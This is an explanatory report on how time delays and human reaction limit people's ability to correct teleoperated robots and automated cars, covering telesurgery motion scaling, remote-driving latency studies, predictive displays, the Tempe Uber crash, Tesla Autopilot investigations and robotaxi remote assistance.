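Passivity methods prevent growing oscillations by controlling energy. A component is passive if it never gives out more energy than it has taken in. Ordinary tissue is passive, and engineers usually assume that the operator's arm behaves as if it were. If the link is passive too, the connected system has no source of energy for a growing oscillation.

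Günter Niemeyer and Jean-Jacques Slotine introduced a way to make the link passive in 1991. Instead of sending velocity $\dot{x}$ and force $F$ directly, the two ends exchange combinations of them, called wave variables:

$$u=\frac{b\dot{x}+F}{\sqrt{2b}},\qquad w=\frac{b\dot{x}-F}{\sqrt{2b}}.$$

The handle sends $u$ to the tool, the tool sends $w$ back, and the designer chooses the constant $b$. The power flowing into the link at the handle is

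$$F\dot{x}=\tfrac12u^2-\tfrac12w^2,$$

so $\tfrac12u^2$ is the power travelling towards the tool and $\tfrac12w^2$ is the power coming back. A constant delay only stores this energy for a while and releases the same amount later. The method works for any constant delay, even if nobody knows its value. It needs an additional safeguard against jitter, because a system that fills gaps by repeating the last wave can release the same energy twice.

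Keeping the system stable this way distorts what the operator feels through the handle. For slow movements and a one-way delay $T$, a tool moving freely feels like a mass of $bT$, and a tool touching something rigid feels like a spring of stiffness $b/T$. With $b=10$ N·s/m and $T=100$ ms, the free tool feels 1 kg heavier, and bone feels like a spring of 100 N/m. A surgeon who presses on the bone with 5 N feels the handle give way by 5 cm. Doubling $b$ makes the bone feel twice as stiff but also doubles the added mass, so only a shorter delay improves both.

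According to Lim and colleagues, the telesurgical systems in use when they wrote did not provide the force feedback these methods require. They also cite research in which force feedback made tasks performed under delay take longer, and they looked for a remedy that does not need it.

### Surgery at a distance

In 2001, surgeons in New York operated on a patient in Strasbourg over a dedicated line with a mean round-trip delay of 155 ms. A Canadian service between two hospitals 400 km apart later completed dozens of operations with delays of 135 to 150 ms. Lim and colleagues found that published limits vary widely. One surgeon reported adapting to 150 ms with very little conscious effort but having to slow down deliberately above 175 to 200 ms. A study of animal operations put the practical upper limit at 320 ms, while other work found impairments at delays as short as 50 ms.

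Motion scaling makes the instrument move less than the surgeon's hand. In Lim and colleagues' version, each small hand movement moves the instrument by a fraction $s$ of the same distance after a delay $d$:

$$x_f(t+d)=x_f(t+d-1)+s\,\bigl[x_l(t)-x_l(t-1)\bigr].$$

Here $x_l$ is the position of the hand and $x_f$ is that of the instrument. At $s=0.2$, moving the hand by 10 mm moves the instrument by 2 mm. Scaling the motion down lowers the gain of the loop between the surgeon and the instrument, which makes overshoot less likely for the reasons given earlier. But the hand runs out of room sooner, so the surgeon has to disengage the instrument with a clutch, move the hand back and engage it again.

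Ten people without telesurgery experience first tested motion scaling with a computer mouse. They clicked on a series of targets using six scaling factors from 0.1 to 1 and round-trip delays of 0, 250, 500 and 750 ms. At every delay above zero, factors of 0.4 and below reduced the total error, which combined overshoot and distance from the target. Only the smallest factors slowed people down, and at 750 ms even those did not, probably because participants spent less time correcting overshoots. The best factor generally fell as the delay grew, but it varied between people and depended on how the researchers weighted speed and error in a combined score.

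Lim and colleagues then used a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot adapted for research, at delays of 200 and 500 ms. Participants moved small objects between pegs while sensors measured the forces on the board and the robot's arms. As expected, larger scaling factors increased the forces, but neither the delay nor the combination of delay and scaling had a significant effect. Small movements were gentler at both delays, so this part of the study supports motion scaling as an aid to precision but does not show that it compensates for delay.

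In *Spatiotemporal Context-dependent Personalized Movement Compensation in Delayed Telemanipulation*, Jiang and Chua (2026) calculated a separate factor for each person, delay, distance and direction by dividing how far the person reached without delay by how far they reached with it. Someone who reaches 20 mm without delay and 25 mm with it gets a factor of 0.8. Twenty participants, three of whom had used the robot before, wore a headset and moved a virtual ring onto a target at delays of 100, 250 and 400 ms. On another day, they used the robot to move a real ring onto a peg at delays of 250 and 400 ms.

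| Measure | Simulation, personal factors against none | Real robot, scaling against none |
|---|---|---|
| First reach past or short of the target | better at every delay, most at 400 ms | better for inward reaches only |
| Error at the end of the movement | better | no consistent gain, and worse at 250 ms |
| Smoothness and straightness | better | better |
| Final error multiplied by completion time | better at every delay | better at both delays |
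| Reported workload | 46 instead of 50 points out of 120 | no clear difference |

On the robot, the product of error and time improved but the error did not, so participants must have finished sooner. Some of this improvement may have come from practice, because in both sessions participants did the delayed trials without help before the trials with scaling.

Jiang and Chua alternated the order in which participants used personal factors and a generic one calculated from the whole group, which makes the comparison fairer. Personal factors had no consistent advantage overall, though they helped with inward reaches, improved the combined score at 400 ms and lowered the reported workload by 3.5 points. On this evidence, a generic factor that gets smaller as delay increases is a reasonable start, although Lim and colleagues argue that every surgeon needs a personal model. In Jiang and Chua's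 data, the generic factor stays at 1 up to a delay of about 100 ms.

Neither study tested a broken connection. In Lim and colleagues' scheme, the instrument stays where it is when messages stop, because no new hand movements arrive. This is safer than continuing to move, but the patient's breathing can still pull tissue against the motionless instrument, and a bleeding vessel keeps bleeding. If a robot received absolute hand positions instead of small movements, it could jump when the link returned, because the surgeon's hand might have moved during the outage. The console therefore has to disengage the instruments after an outage and let the surgeon re-engage them deliberately. Hospitals also need a surgical team at the patient's side who can take over at a local console, or remove the robot and operate by hand. For an injury during an outage, the intervention time is how long that team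 takes to intervene, including the time to get the robot out of the way.

### Steady and unsteady delay on the road

A remote driver can't usually stop and wait, so the pattern of the delay matters as well as its size. Liu, Kwak and colleagues, in *Investigating Remote Driving over the LTE Network*, measured round-trip times of 56 to 358 ms, with a mean of 98 ms, while driving 22 miles on a 4G network. They then asked 11 people to steer a car built at a tenth of full size around an indoor track, using only its video and readings of the distance to obstacles. Each person drove five laps without added delay, five with a variable delay modelled on the measurements, and five with a constant delay equal to the longest one. The results relative to driving without added delay were as follows:

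| Added delay | Lap time | Lane-crossing errors |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, 358 ms | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| Variable, mean 95 ms | 2 times | 3 times |

The variable delay did more harm, although it averaged only about a quarter of the constant one. Participants said they could not tell whether a command had taken effect or where the car actually was. Some resorted to stop-and-go driving, which earlier studies had reported only for constant delays of more than a second. With the constant delay, the picture looked normal, so most drivers started too fast and made many errors. They then adjusted until they were nearly as quick as without delay.

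The constant delay corresponds to holding every video frame until it is as old as the slowest one, much as networked predictive control removes jitter from commands. Liu and colleagues expect a method that balances the size of the delay against its variability to work even better. But holding frames back also delays the driver's first sight of every hazard. At 50 km/h, a delay of 358 ms instead of 95 ms lets the car travel another 3.7 m before the driver sees a child step into the road. The experiment included no such event and measured lane keeping at a scaled speed limit of 3 km/h, on bends sharper than those on real streets. Its result therefore supports steady delay for steering but does not show whether a shorter, variable delay would be better in an emergency.

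A weak connection also degrades the video, because remote-driving systems compress it more when network coverage is poor, making small or distant objects harder to recognise. Hoffmann, Willert and colleagues expected this to affect how quickly operators react to moving obstacles, and their user study, *Quantifying the Influence of Image Quality on Operator Reaction Times for Teleoperated Road Vehicles*, found a significant effect of image quality on performance. In *How Well Do Drivers Adapt to Remote Operation?*, by Hardin, Salvini and colleagues, working drivers said that compressed video made their surroundings harder to make out and increased the strain. Longer link delays and slower recognition can therefore occur together, and both lengthen the intervention time.

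### Where does performance first drop?

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses*, looked for the delay at which people begin to do worse. Ten participants used a joystick to steer a simulated mobile robot along a route, with 0 to 500 ms of delay between the joystick and the robot. As the delay grew, they drove more slowly and strayed further from the path. Speed and accuracy both showed their first significant drop between neighbouring delay steps from 200 to 300 ms. Electrical brain signals associated with mental workload changed at a shorter delay, between 100 and 200 ms.

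Chen and colleagues suggest 400 ms as the maximum allowable delay, but this does not follow from their results. They found no significant change in speed or brain signals between 400 and 500 ms, and took this to mean that people had reached the limit of their ability to compensate. Ten people are too few to show that nothing changed, and performance had already fallen well before 400 ms.

Papers on remote driving often cite 300 ms as the limit instead. *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving* (2025) links the figure to a driving-simulator experiment that Stefan Neumeier and co-workers published in 2019. Their 28 participants drove gradually worse as the delay increased, but the decline became statistically significant only near 300 ms round-trip. Neumeier's doctoral thesis, *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday's Traffic Scenarios* (2023),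 shows the experiment's four courses for constant delays: a long road, a winding track, a pylon course and a parking task. *High Latency Unmanned Ground Vehicle Teleoperation Enhancement by Presentation of Estimated Future* (Moniruzzaman, Rassau and colleagues, 2022) cites the same number from other studies, in which people had to follow a moving target.

Neither paper gives a speed for the 300 ms figure, so it can't serve as a safety limit. A car covers 1.7 m in 300 ms at 20 km/h but 8.3 m at 100 km/h. The latency at which a decline becomes statistically significant also depends on the number of participants, since a larger experiment can detect a smaller effect. In an earlier simulator study by Musicant, Botzer and Shoval, described in the Ariel paper, drivers on roads between towns made sharp steering movements more often at 150 ms than at 50 ms, and more often still at 250 ms.

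A speed limit that depends on the delay would make more sense. If the car may travel no more than 2 m during the round-trip delay, it can drive at 48 km/h with a delay of 150 ms but only at 24 km/h with 300 ms. Neumeier developed a more complete version, which recommends a speed based on the current delay, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the braking distance and the curves on the route. The drivers in Hardin and colleagues' study wanted the vehicle to adjust its top speed automatically to network conditions. They normally drove below 35 mph (56 km/h), and one considered a 4G connection unsuitable for motorway speeds.

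### Drawing the car where it should be now

A predictive display shows remote drivers where their vehicle should be now, instead of where it was when the camera took the picture. In the simplest version, a computer multiplies the vehicle's last known speed by the delay and draws an outline that far ahead. At 50 km/h and 150 ms, the outline is 2.1 m in front of the vehicle's position in the video. A better version also uses the steering and braking commands that the vehicle has not yet carried out, as predictor feedback does.

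The benefits of predictive displays are clearest when delays are long. In a simulation by Mark Brudnak, summarised in the Ariel paper, a 500 ms delay cut average speed by 30% and increased deviation from the path by 148%. With a predictive display, the same delay cut speed by 9% and increased deviation by 60%. Moniruzzaman and colleagues shifted or zoomed the delayed video itself to approximate the driver's current view. In their tests, which used a commercial racing game, a 900 ms delay increased completion time by up to 205%. Shifting the picture shortened the delayed drives by up to 26% and reduced the number of steering oscillations by up to 66%. Even if the largest increase in completion time and the largest reduction applied to the same drive, it would still have taken more than twice as long as a drive without delay.

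An outline of the driver's own car can mislead the driver about the distance to other vehicles. Suppose the delay is 400 ms and every car is travelling at 50 km/h. The display moves the outline forward by 5.6 m but leaves the other cars where they were in the last camera image. The gap to the car ahead looks 5.6 m too short, so the driver may brake unnecessarily. An oncoming car looks 5.6 m farther away than it is, and the driver could turn across its path as a result.

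The Ariel experiment is one of the few to test such a display in traffic. Twenty-nine students drove simulated town routes under three conditions: with a 50 ms delay, with a 150 ms delay, and with a 150 ms delay plus a black shape showing where the car would be 150 ms later at constant velocity. They had to deal with pedestrians, traffic lights, stopped cars and gaps in oncoming traffic. The display did not significantly change completion times, navigation errors, crashes or workload. With the display, drivers braked 2.2 times as hard in one left turn as they did at 50 ms without it, and more gently in one overtaking task. With so many comparisons, some of these differences may be chance. But the display's design could explain the harder braking in the left turn, because the shape disappears when the car stands still, as speed multiplied by delay is then zero, and reappears when the car pulls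 away.

The Ariel paper concludes that people tolerate a 150 ms delay well, which leaves little for a display to improve. The crash figures don't support that much confidence. Drivers had no crashes at 50 ms and three in each of the two conditions at 150 ms. If the delay made no difference, all six crashes would fall in the 150 ms drives about 8% of the time. The figures therefore don't prove that the delay is dangerous, but they do give some reason for concern.

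In *The Predictive Corridor*, Graf, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2020) tested a display that shows both the car's predicted position and where it would stop if the driver braked fully. It builds on an earlier idea, the free corridor, a stretch of road on which the car can stop by itself if the link fails. Thirty-two people drove a simulated car with a constant round-trip delay of 400 ms and a speed limit of 15 km/h. They changed lanes between cones and stopped at a line, five times each with the corridor and five times without.

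With the corridor, drivers hit 0.74 fewer cones on average, stopped 0.56 m further from the line and reported a slightly lower workload. Graf and colleagues report the difference in cones as significant, but the result is weak because it passes the usual threshold only in a one-sided test, which assumes in advance that the corridor can't make driving worse. The researchers also allowed only 115 ms for the driver to react and begin braking, far less than the 1.5 seconds often quoted for a surprise on the road. At 15 km/h, a driver who took 1.5 seconds would stop almost 6 m beyond the end of the corridor.

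Neither display predicted the movement of other road users. The Ariel display forecast only the driver's own car, although there were other road users on the routes. Graf and colleagues' course had no traffic. An earlier display by Graf and co-workers forecast other vehicles, but this trial did not test that function. Of the six earlier trials listed in the Ariel paper, only one included another vehicle, which the participants had to follow.

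Both experiments used a constant delay that the display was designed for, so neither tested what happens when the prediction is wrong. On a real network, the delay might rise from 400 to 600 ms before the display adjusts. At 50 km/h, the display would then draw the car 2.8 m behind its true position, and a driver trying to stop at a line would overrun it. An experimenter could change the delay without adjusting the display and measure how long drivers take to notice.

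### What working remote drivers have

Hardin and colleagues surveyed 16 professional remote drivers at five companies and interviewed four drivers. They write that most companies do not seem to use predictive displays, but this is their own observation, not a finding from the interviews. One driver thought developers should make augmented-reality displays a top priority and suggested overlays that show how the car will accelerate and brake.

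Without such aids, the drivers learned to allow for the delay. Some felt they had adapted after one or two drives, others after several weeks or a couple of months. One said it took up to six months for the brain to be "fully re-programmed". These drivers had months of daily practice, while participants in the simulator studies had minutes, so the experiments may exaggerate the effect of a steady delay on professionals. Even with this practice, 69% of the 16 drivers found remote driving more stressful than sitting in the car as a safety driver, and none found it less stressful. Most never drove for more than two hours at a time.

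They also feared losing the connection altogether. If that happened, their vehicles could carry out an emergency manoeuvre by themselves, but the driver could only wait for the link to return and might feel "completely disempowered". One recommended a separate telephone line to the car so that the driver could still talk to the passengers or the police.

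## Can a driver or a remote assistant correct an automated car in time?

Remote drivers steer continuously, so they always know that the next correction is up to them. Most people who supervise automated cars do much less. They sit behind the wheel while software drives, or wait in an office until a car sends them a question. Crash investigations show that these supervisors can be late to learn that something is wrong.

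### The Tempe crash

Shortly before ten in the evening on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 with an experimental driving system built by Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the car's recorded data. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this timeline:

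| Time before impact (s) | Speed (mph) | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Standing still, then along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between the same two |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then along the next lane to the left |
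| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was crossing from left to right, but none of the predictions before the last row put her in the car's path. The software predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and from a typical goal for its class. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. But each time the classification changed, the software discarded the previous positions, and so lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. It treated an unknown object as stationary. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was not at a crosswalk and the designers had not allowed for people crossing elsewhere.

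A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would still have left the car enough room to stop. Its recorded speeds imply that it was about 48 m from her at that moment, and simple arithmetic gives a stopping distance of about 42 m, even within the limits Uber had set on the software's braking.

### One second without braking

Those limits were 7 m/s² for deceleration and 5 m/s³ for jerk, the rate at which deceleration increases. Braking therefore took 1.4 seconds to reach the deceleration limit. Uber relied on the operator to handle any emergency that required braking beyond these limits.

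At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer right to avoid the woman. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then began what Uber called "action suppression", withholding braking for one second while it checked the hazard and calculated another path, unless the operator took over first. Uber had added this pause because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each of them would have been dangerous.

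No alarm sounded during that one-second pause, which ended 0.2 seconds before impact. By then the software could not avoid the collision within its limits, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact of an unavoidable collision. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

An alert 0.2 seconds before impact comes too late for a person to act on. Nineteen minutes earlier, the same operator had needed three seconds, close to the average in experiments, to take control after an alert that the system was disengaging. The operator touched the wheel so soon after the final alert that they were probably reacting to the sight of the woman rather than to the alert. Investigators later concluded that a mobile phone had distracted the operator. But to stop in time, even a watchful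 operator would have had to start braking hard about 1.3 seconds before impact, just before the software registered an emergency. The operator's task was therefore to spot a danger that the software had not yet recognised.

How much difference would braking have made at 1.2 seconds? The car was about 22 m from the woman. The following impact speeds are arithmetic from the recorded speeds and assume that braking starts from zero:

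| Braking from 1.2 s before impact | Impact speed (mph) | Impact energy compared with the actual crash |
|---|---|---|
| 7 m/s² immediately | about 17 | 20% |
| Building up to 7 m/s² at 20 m/s³ | about 23 | 35% |
| Building up at 5 m/s³, Uber's limit | 34 to 35 | 78% |
| No emergency braking, as happened | about 39 | 100% |

Removing the one-second pause would have helped little without a higher jerk limit. The car was already slowing slightly for a planned turn. If braking had increased from there within Uber's jerk limit, the impact speed would have been about 30 mph, still much higher than with immediate full braking.

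The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and Volvo's brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. It had made these changes by then:

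- The software kept an object's previous positions when its classification changed.
- Uber removed action suppression and let the software brake hard even when it could only reduce the impact.
- The jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, with the radars on separate frequencies and a rule for which system had priority.

Uber reported no increase in false alarms at up to 25 mph. It also replayed the recorded sensor data through the new software, which correctly classified the woman from 88 m away and began controlled braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The company ran this simulation itself, on a crash it had already studied in detail, so the result does not show how the new software would perform in another unexpected situation.

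### Tesla drivers who had time to act

The Tempe software recognised the danger too late for a person to respond. In many crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and speed control, the danger was visible for much longer. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver has to watch the road throughout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after Teslas repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier accidents.

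NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers 16 crashes with first responder or road maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact, which left no time for a driver who had waited until then to take over. But where video existed, the scene ahead had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact, although the cars detected hands on the steering wheel in all 11.

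The regulator's later and larger analysis, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), includes 109 crashes in which a Tesla hit something in its path and investigators could estimate how long an attentive driver would have seen it coming:

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
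| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Among 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than one second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all.

These visibility times overstate how long a driver had to correct the car, because the automation has not yet made an error when the hazard first becomes visible. Suppose a Tesla is travelling at 65 mph (105 km/h) and a stationary fire engine comes into view eight seconds ahead. A car stopping comfortably, at 3 m/s², would start braking 4.8 seconds before reaching it. Until then, the driver cannot tell from the car's behaviour that anything is wrong. Hard braking, at 8 m/s², has to begin at least 1.8 seconds before reaching the fire engine. The driver therefore has three seconds between the first sign of the error and the last chance to stop. That is enough for someone who is watching the road,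 but leaves little margin for someone who has to look up from a phone and work out what is happening. A cautious driver can gain time by braking before the automation has clearly failed, but one who frequently does this gets little benefit from the system.

Tesla's monitoring at the time relied on drivers touching the wheel, which proved to be a poor measure of attention. NHTSA found that nine of the 11 drivers with detailed data received no warning to pay attention until the last minute before the crash. Four received none at all during that stretch of automated driving. They had satisfied the system's test for an engaged driver but did not respond to a stationary vehicle ahead.

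These analyses are strong evidence that drivers using Autopilot can miss a danger they have time to avoid, but they do not show how often this happens. Investigators looked at crashes, so the analyses leave out the many occasions when a driver braked in time. Tesla's data also missed some crashes, because the company mostly received reports when airbags or similar devices had fired, and NHTSA notes that airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. The analyses therefore provide no failure rate to compare with that of ordinary driving or other companies' systems.

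### When the override causes the crash

A driver can also override the automation without meaning to. Autopilot combines lane keeping with a cruise control that adjusts speed to traffic. If the driver turned the wheel firmly enough, the lane keeping switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car then continued at speed with nobody steering. NHTSA attributed 55 of the crashes it analyzed in detail to this kind of override. Of those crashes, 43 happened less than five seconds after the lane keeping switched off.

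Autopilot also resisted manual steering, and it disengaged when a driver steered against that resistance. The competing systems that NHTSA tested let drivers steer and suspended lane centring until they had finished. NHTSA argued that Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Drivers may put off a small correction if they expect it to end the automation.

Even a deliberate override can go wrong. In an incident before the Tempe crash, an Uber operator took over and steered away from an oncoming vehicle that had entered the lane, but hit a parked car, according to the NTSB. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes another override. An override before a crash does not by itself establish its cause, since a driver may take over because a collision is already close.

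### Where the Tesla investigations stand

NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024 because Tesla had recalled the system. In its closing summary, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. It counted at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that Tesla did not accept the regulator's analysis but carried out the recall voluntarily. The recall covered 2.03 million cars, and its software update made warnings more prominent, added checks on the driver and allowed the car to suspend lane keeping for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

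The regulator opened a new inquiry that same month into whether the update worked, citing crashes in cars that already had it. Digital Trends' overview from October 2026 lists no outcome. Attention has since moved to Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.88 million cars (*Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged*, 2025). Bloomberg Law's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Faces Another Federal Safety Probe* (2025) reported that the regulator knew of 58 incidents at the time, including cars running red lights and driving in the wrong direction. The investigation was still running in March 2026, according to Electrek.

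Another inquiry, into glare, dust and other conditions that impair the cameras, bears most directly on whether drivers can intervene in time. FSD is supposed to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes investigators reviewed, FSD either missed the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine incidents. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry, which now covers about 3.2 million cars, to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall.

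On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through cones and flares into a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was on and that he had been asleep. According to Digital Trends, nobody has independently confirmed that FSD was active. If his account is accurate, the driver had full authority to override the car but could not have responded unless an alarm woke him.

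### What remote assistants do

In a robotaxi with nobody behind the wheel, the nearest available person may be in an office hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. Most companies use remote assistance, in which that person answers questions or approves a plan while the car keeps driving itself. Waymo, the largest American operator, says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its assistants respond when a car's software requests information and do not watch the cars continuously. The software may use or reject their advice.

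In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about these operations. The findings appeared in March in the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. They include the following latencies between cars and assistants:

| Company | Usual one-way latency (ms) | Worst case (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | – |
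| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | not provided | not provided |

*A dash means that the findings give no figure.*

The figures are hard to compare. The Senate office calls them averages, but Waymo describes its own as medians. Half of Waymo's messages therefore take longer than its figure, and a median does not show how much longer. The findings also do not specify whether the times include delays from the camera, video encoding and display.

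The Senate office compares these latencies with the 300 ms round trip from Neumeier's simulator experiment. Waymo's one-way latencies of 150 ms and 250 ms amount to round trips of about 300 ms and 500 ms. But participants in the experiment steered continuously, whereas a remote assistant answers a question. The Senate office acknowledges that no research has established what latency is dangerous for remote assistance.

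For a remote assistant, the time needed to understand the question matters much more than network delay. Suppose a car travelling at 35 mph (56 km/h) sends a question, and the assistant takes three seconds to look at the video and reply. With Waymo's domestic latency, the answer arrives after 3.3 seconds, when the car has travelled 52 m. With an assistant abroad, it arrives after 3.5 seconds, when the car has travelled 55 m. The car could have stopped in about 15 m by braking hard. A faster link would still not allow the assistant to prevent an imminent collision.

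The Senate office argues that distance itself adds risk, and Waymo's figures partly support this. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that about half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines. Light in optical fibre takes at least 55 ms to travel the roughly 11,000 km from California, which accounts for about half of the extra 100 ms of delay. However, this delay matters less than whether the assistant knows American road rules. Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a local driving licence but not an American one, and the Senate office found no other company with a similar policy.

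### How often do the cars need help?

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene, so outsiders cannot tell whether assistance is occasional or routine, or how much the assistants' error rate would matter.

Waymo's staffing figures set an upper limit on how much time remote assistants can spend on each ride. In February 2026, the company had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. Its cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were always busy, they could spend an average of no more than about 106 seconds on each ride. That would rule out continuous remote driving but still allow several brief questions per ride. The 70 assistants include a team that deals with collisions and emergency services, which leaves less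 time for ordinary questions.

One assistant can serve 43 cars only if most of them need no help at any given moment. A network failure or a flooded road could make many cars request help at once. The wait for a free assistant could then be much longer than any link delay, and average latency would not show this.

Tesla told the Senate office that its remote staff can go beyond giving advice and take control of a car, driving it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). At that speed, the car would stay within the earlier example's limit of 2 m per round trip even if the round trip took almost 450 ms. But if something unexpected happens and the remote driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, a car with a 300 ms round trip covers 8 m before it begins to brake. Tesla supplied neither an average nor a worst-case latency, so nobody outside the company can check how well the speed limit suits the link's latency.

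### The companies' reply and the Austin school bus

The companies answered that remote assistance cannot make their cars unsafe, because the automated system remains responsible for driving and would ignore dangerous or outdated advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". This is a reasonable defence against some errors. If an assistant approves a lane change just before another car moves alongside, the robotaxi can detect that car with its own sensors and cancel the manoeuvre without waiting for a human.

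An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 shows where the defence fails. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. Texas law requires traffic to stop then. A Waymo car with nobody inside approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Its software then sent an assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

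The car's software had made the right decision, but the remote assistant's advice reversed it. The software could have rejected the advice, but it had requested help because it was uncertain, so it had little basis for judging the advice wrong. A car can readily reject advice that contradicts clear sensor data, but this protection is weakest in the uncertain situations where the car needs human help.

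The Senate office asked whether a slow connection had given the assistant outdated information, or whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence. The NTSB's preliminary account contains no evidence of either. The assistant was in the United States, where Waymo's median latency is 150 ms. The bus was stationary throughout, and another vehicle had time to pass it between the car's question and the assistant's answer. A picture half a second old would have shown the same bus with the same signals. On the evidence so far, this was an error of judgement. The investigation has not yet explained it, and the assistant may have misread the scene or the question, or the video may have been unclear.

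Waymo's cars had also passed stopped school buses because of errors in their own software. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces a series of violations to an August 2025 update that changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were blocking it, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. In November, two months before the incident on 12 January, Waymo changed the software so that it no longer put clearing the way ahead of staying stopped for a bus. That change cannot help if an assistant has told the car that the bus's signals are off.

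In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the known violations had happened after it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo's response that it had received no citations since March. Waymo points out that human drivers do the same thing far more often, citing more than 10,000 violations a year around Austin's school buses in a statement to CBS News. Five other vehicles also passed the bus on 12 January. The comparison with human drivers puts the risk in proportion, but it cannot show who is safer without the number of school buses each group encountered. It also does not show whether assistants improve the cars' decisions, which would require the number of correct and incorrect answers they give.

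### Which decisions each helper can affect

A driver behind the wheel can correct an error that develops over several seconds if they are watching the road and not waiting for an alarm. In both the Tesla crashes and the Tempe crash, the person's best chance to intervene came before the software detected the error. The hazard was visible for less than two seconds in only eight of the 109 Tesla crashes with visibility data, so inattention was a bigger obstacle than reaction time. The Tempe operator was worse off in that the software gave no usable warning, but the woman had been crossing the road for more than five seconds before the impact.

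Low speed gives a person more time to intervene but doesn't make them more attentive. Tesla's Summon function lets owners use a phone app to bring their car to them across a car park and to stop it on the way. In two crashes, snow covered the front cameras and the car drove into parked vehicles. NHTSA found that the app showed the blocked camera view, but neither user stopped the car. Electrek reports that the damage was minor and that the regulator closed its investigation in April 2026 after finding that fewer than 1% of sessions had led to an incident.

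A remote assistant can influence decisions that can safely wait, such as whether a lane is closed, which way to go around a blockage or whether a stopped bus is still loading. For these decisions, an accurate answer after ten seconds is better than a wrong one after two. Companies could reduce the risk of mistakes by having a second person confirm any answer that would release a car from a legally required stop. The car would stand still a little longer, but that is usually safe. An assistant can also help after a crash. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

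A remote driver can do somewhat more, such as moving a stranded car out of an intersection, if the car moves slowly enough to allow for the delay. Experiments on remote driving give little reason to expect that someone who has just connected to a car travelling at normal traffic speed could understand the situation and prevent a crash.

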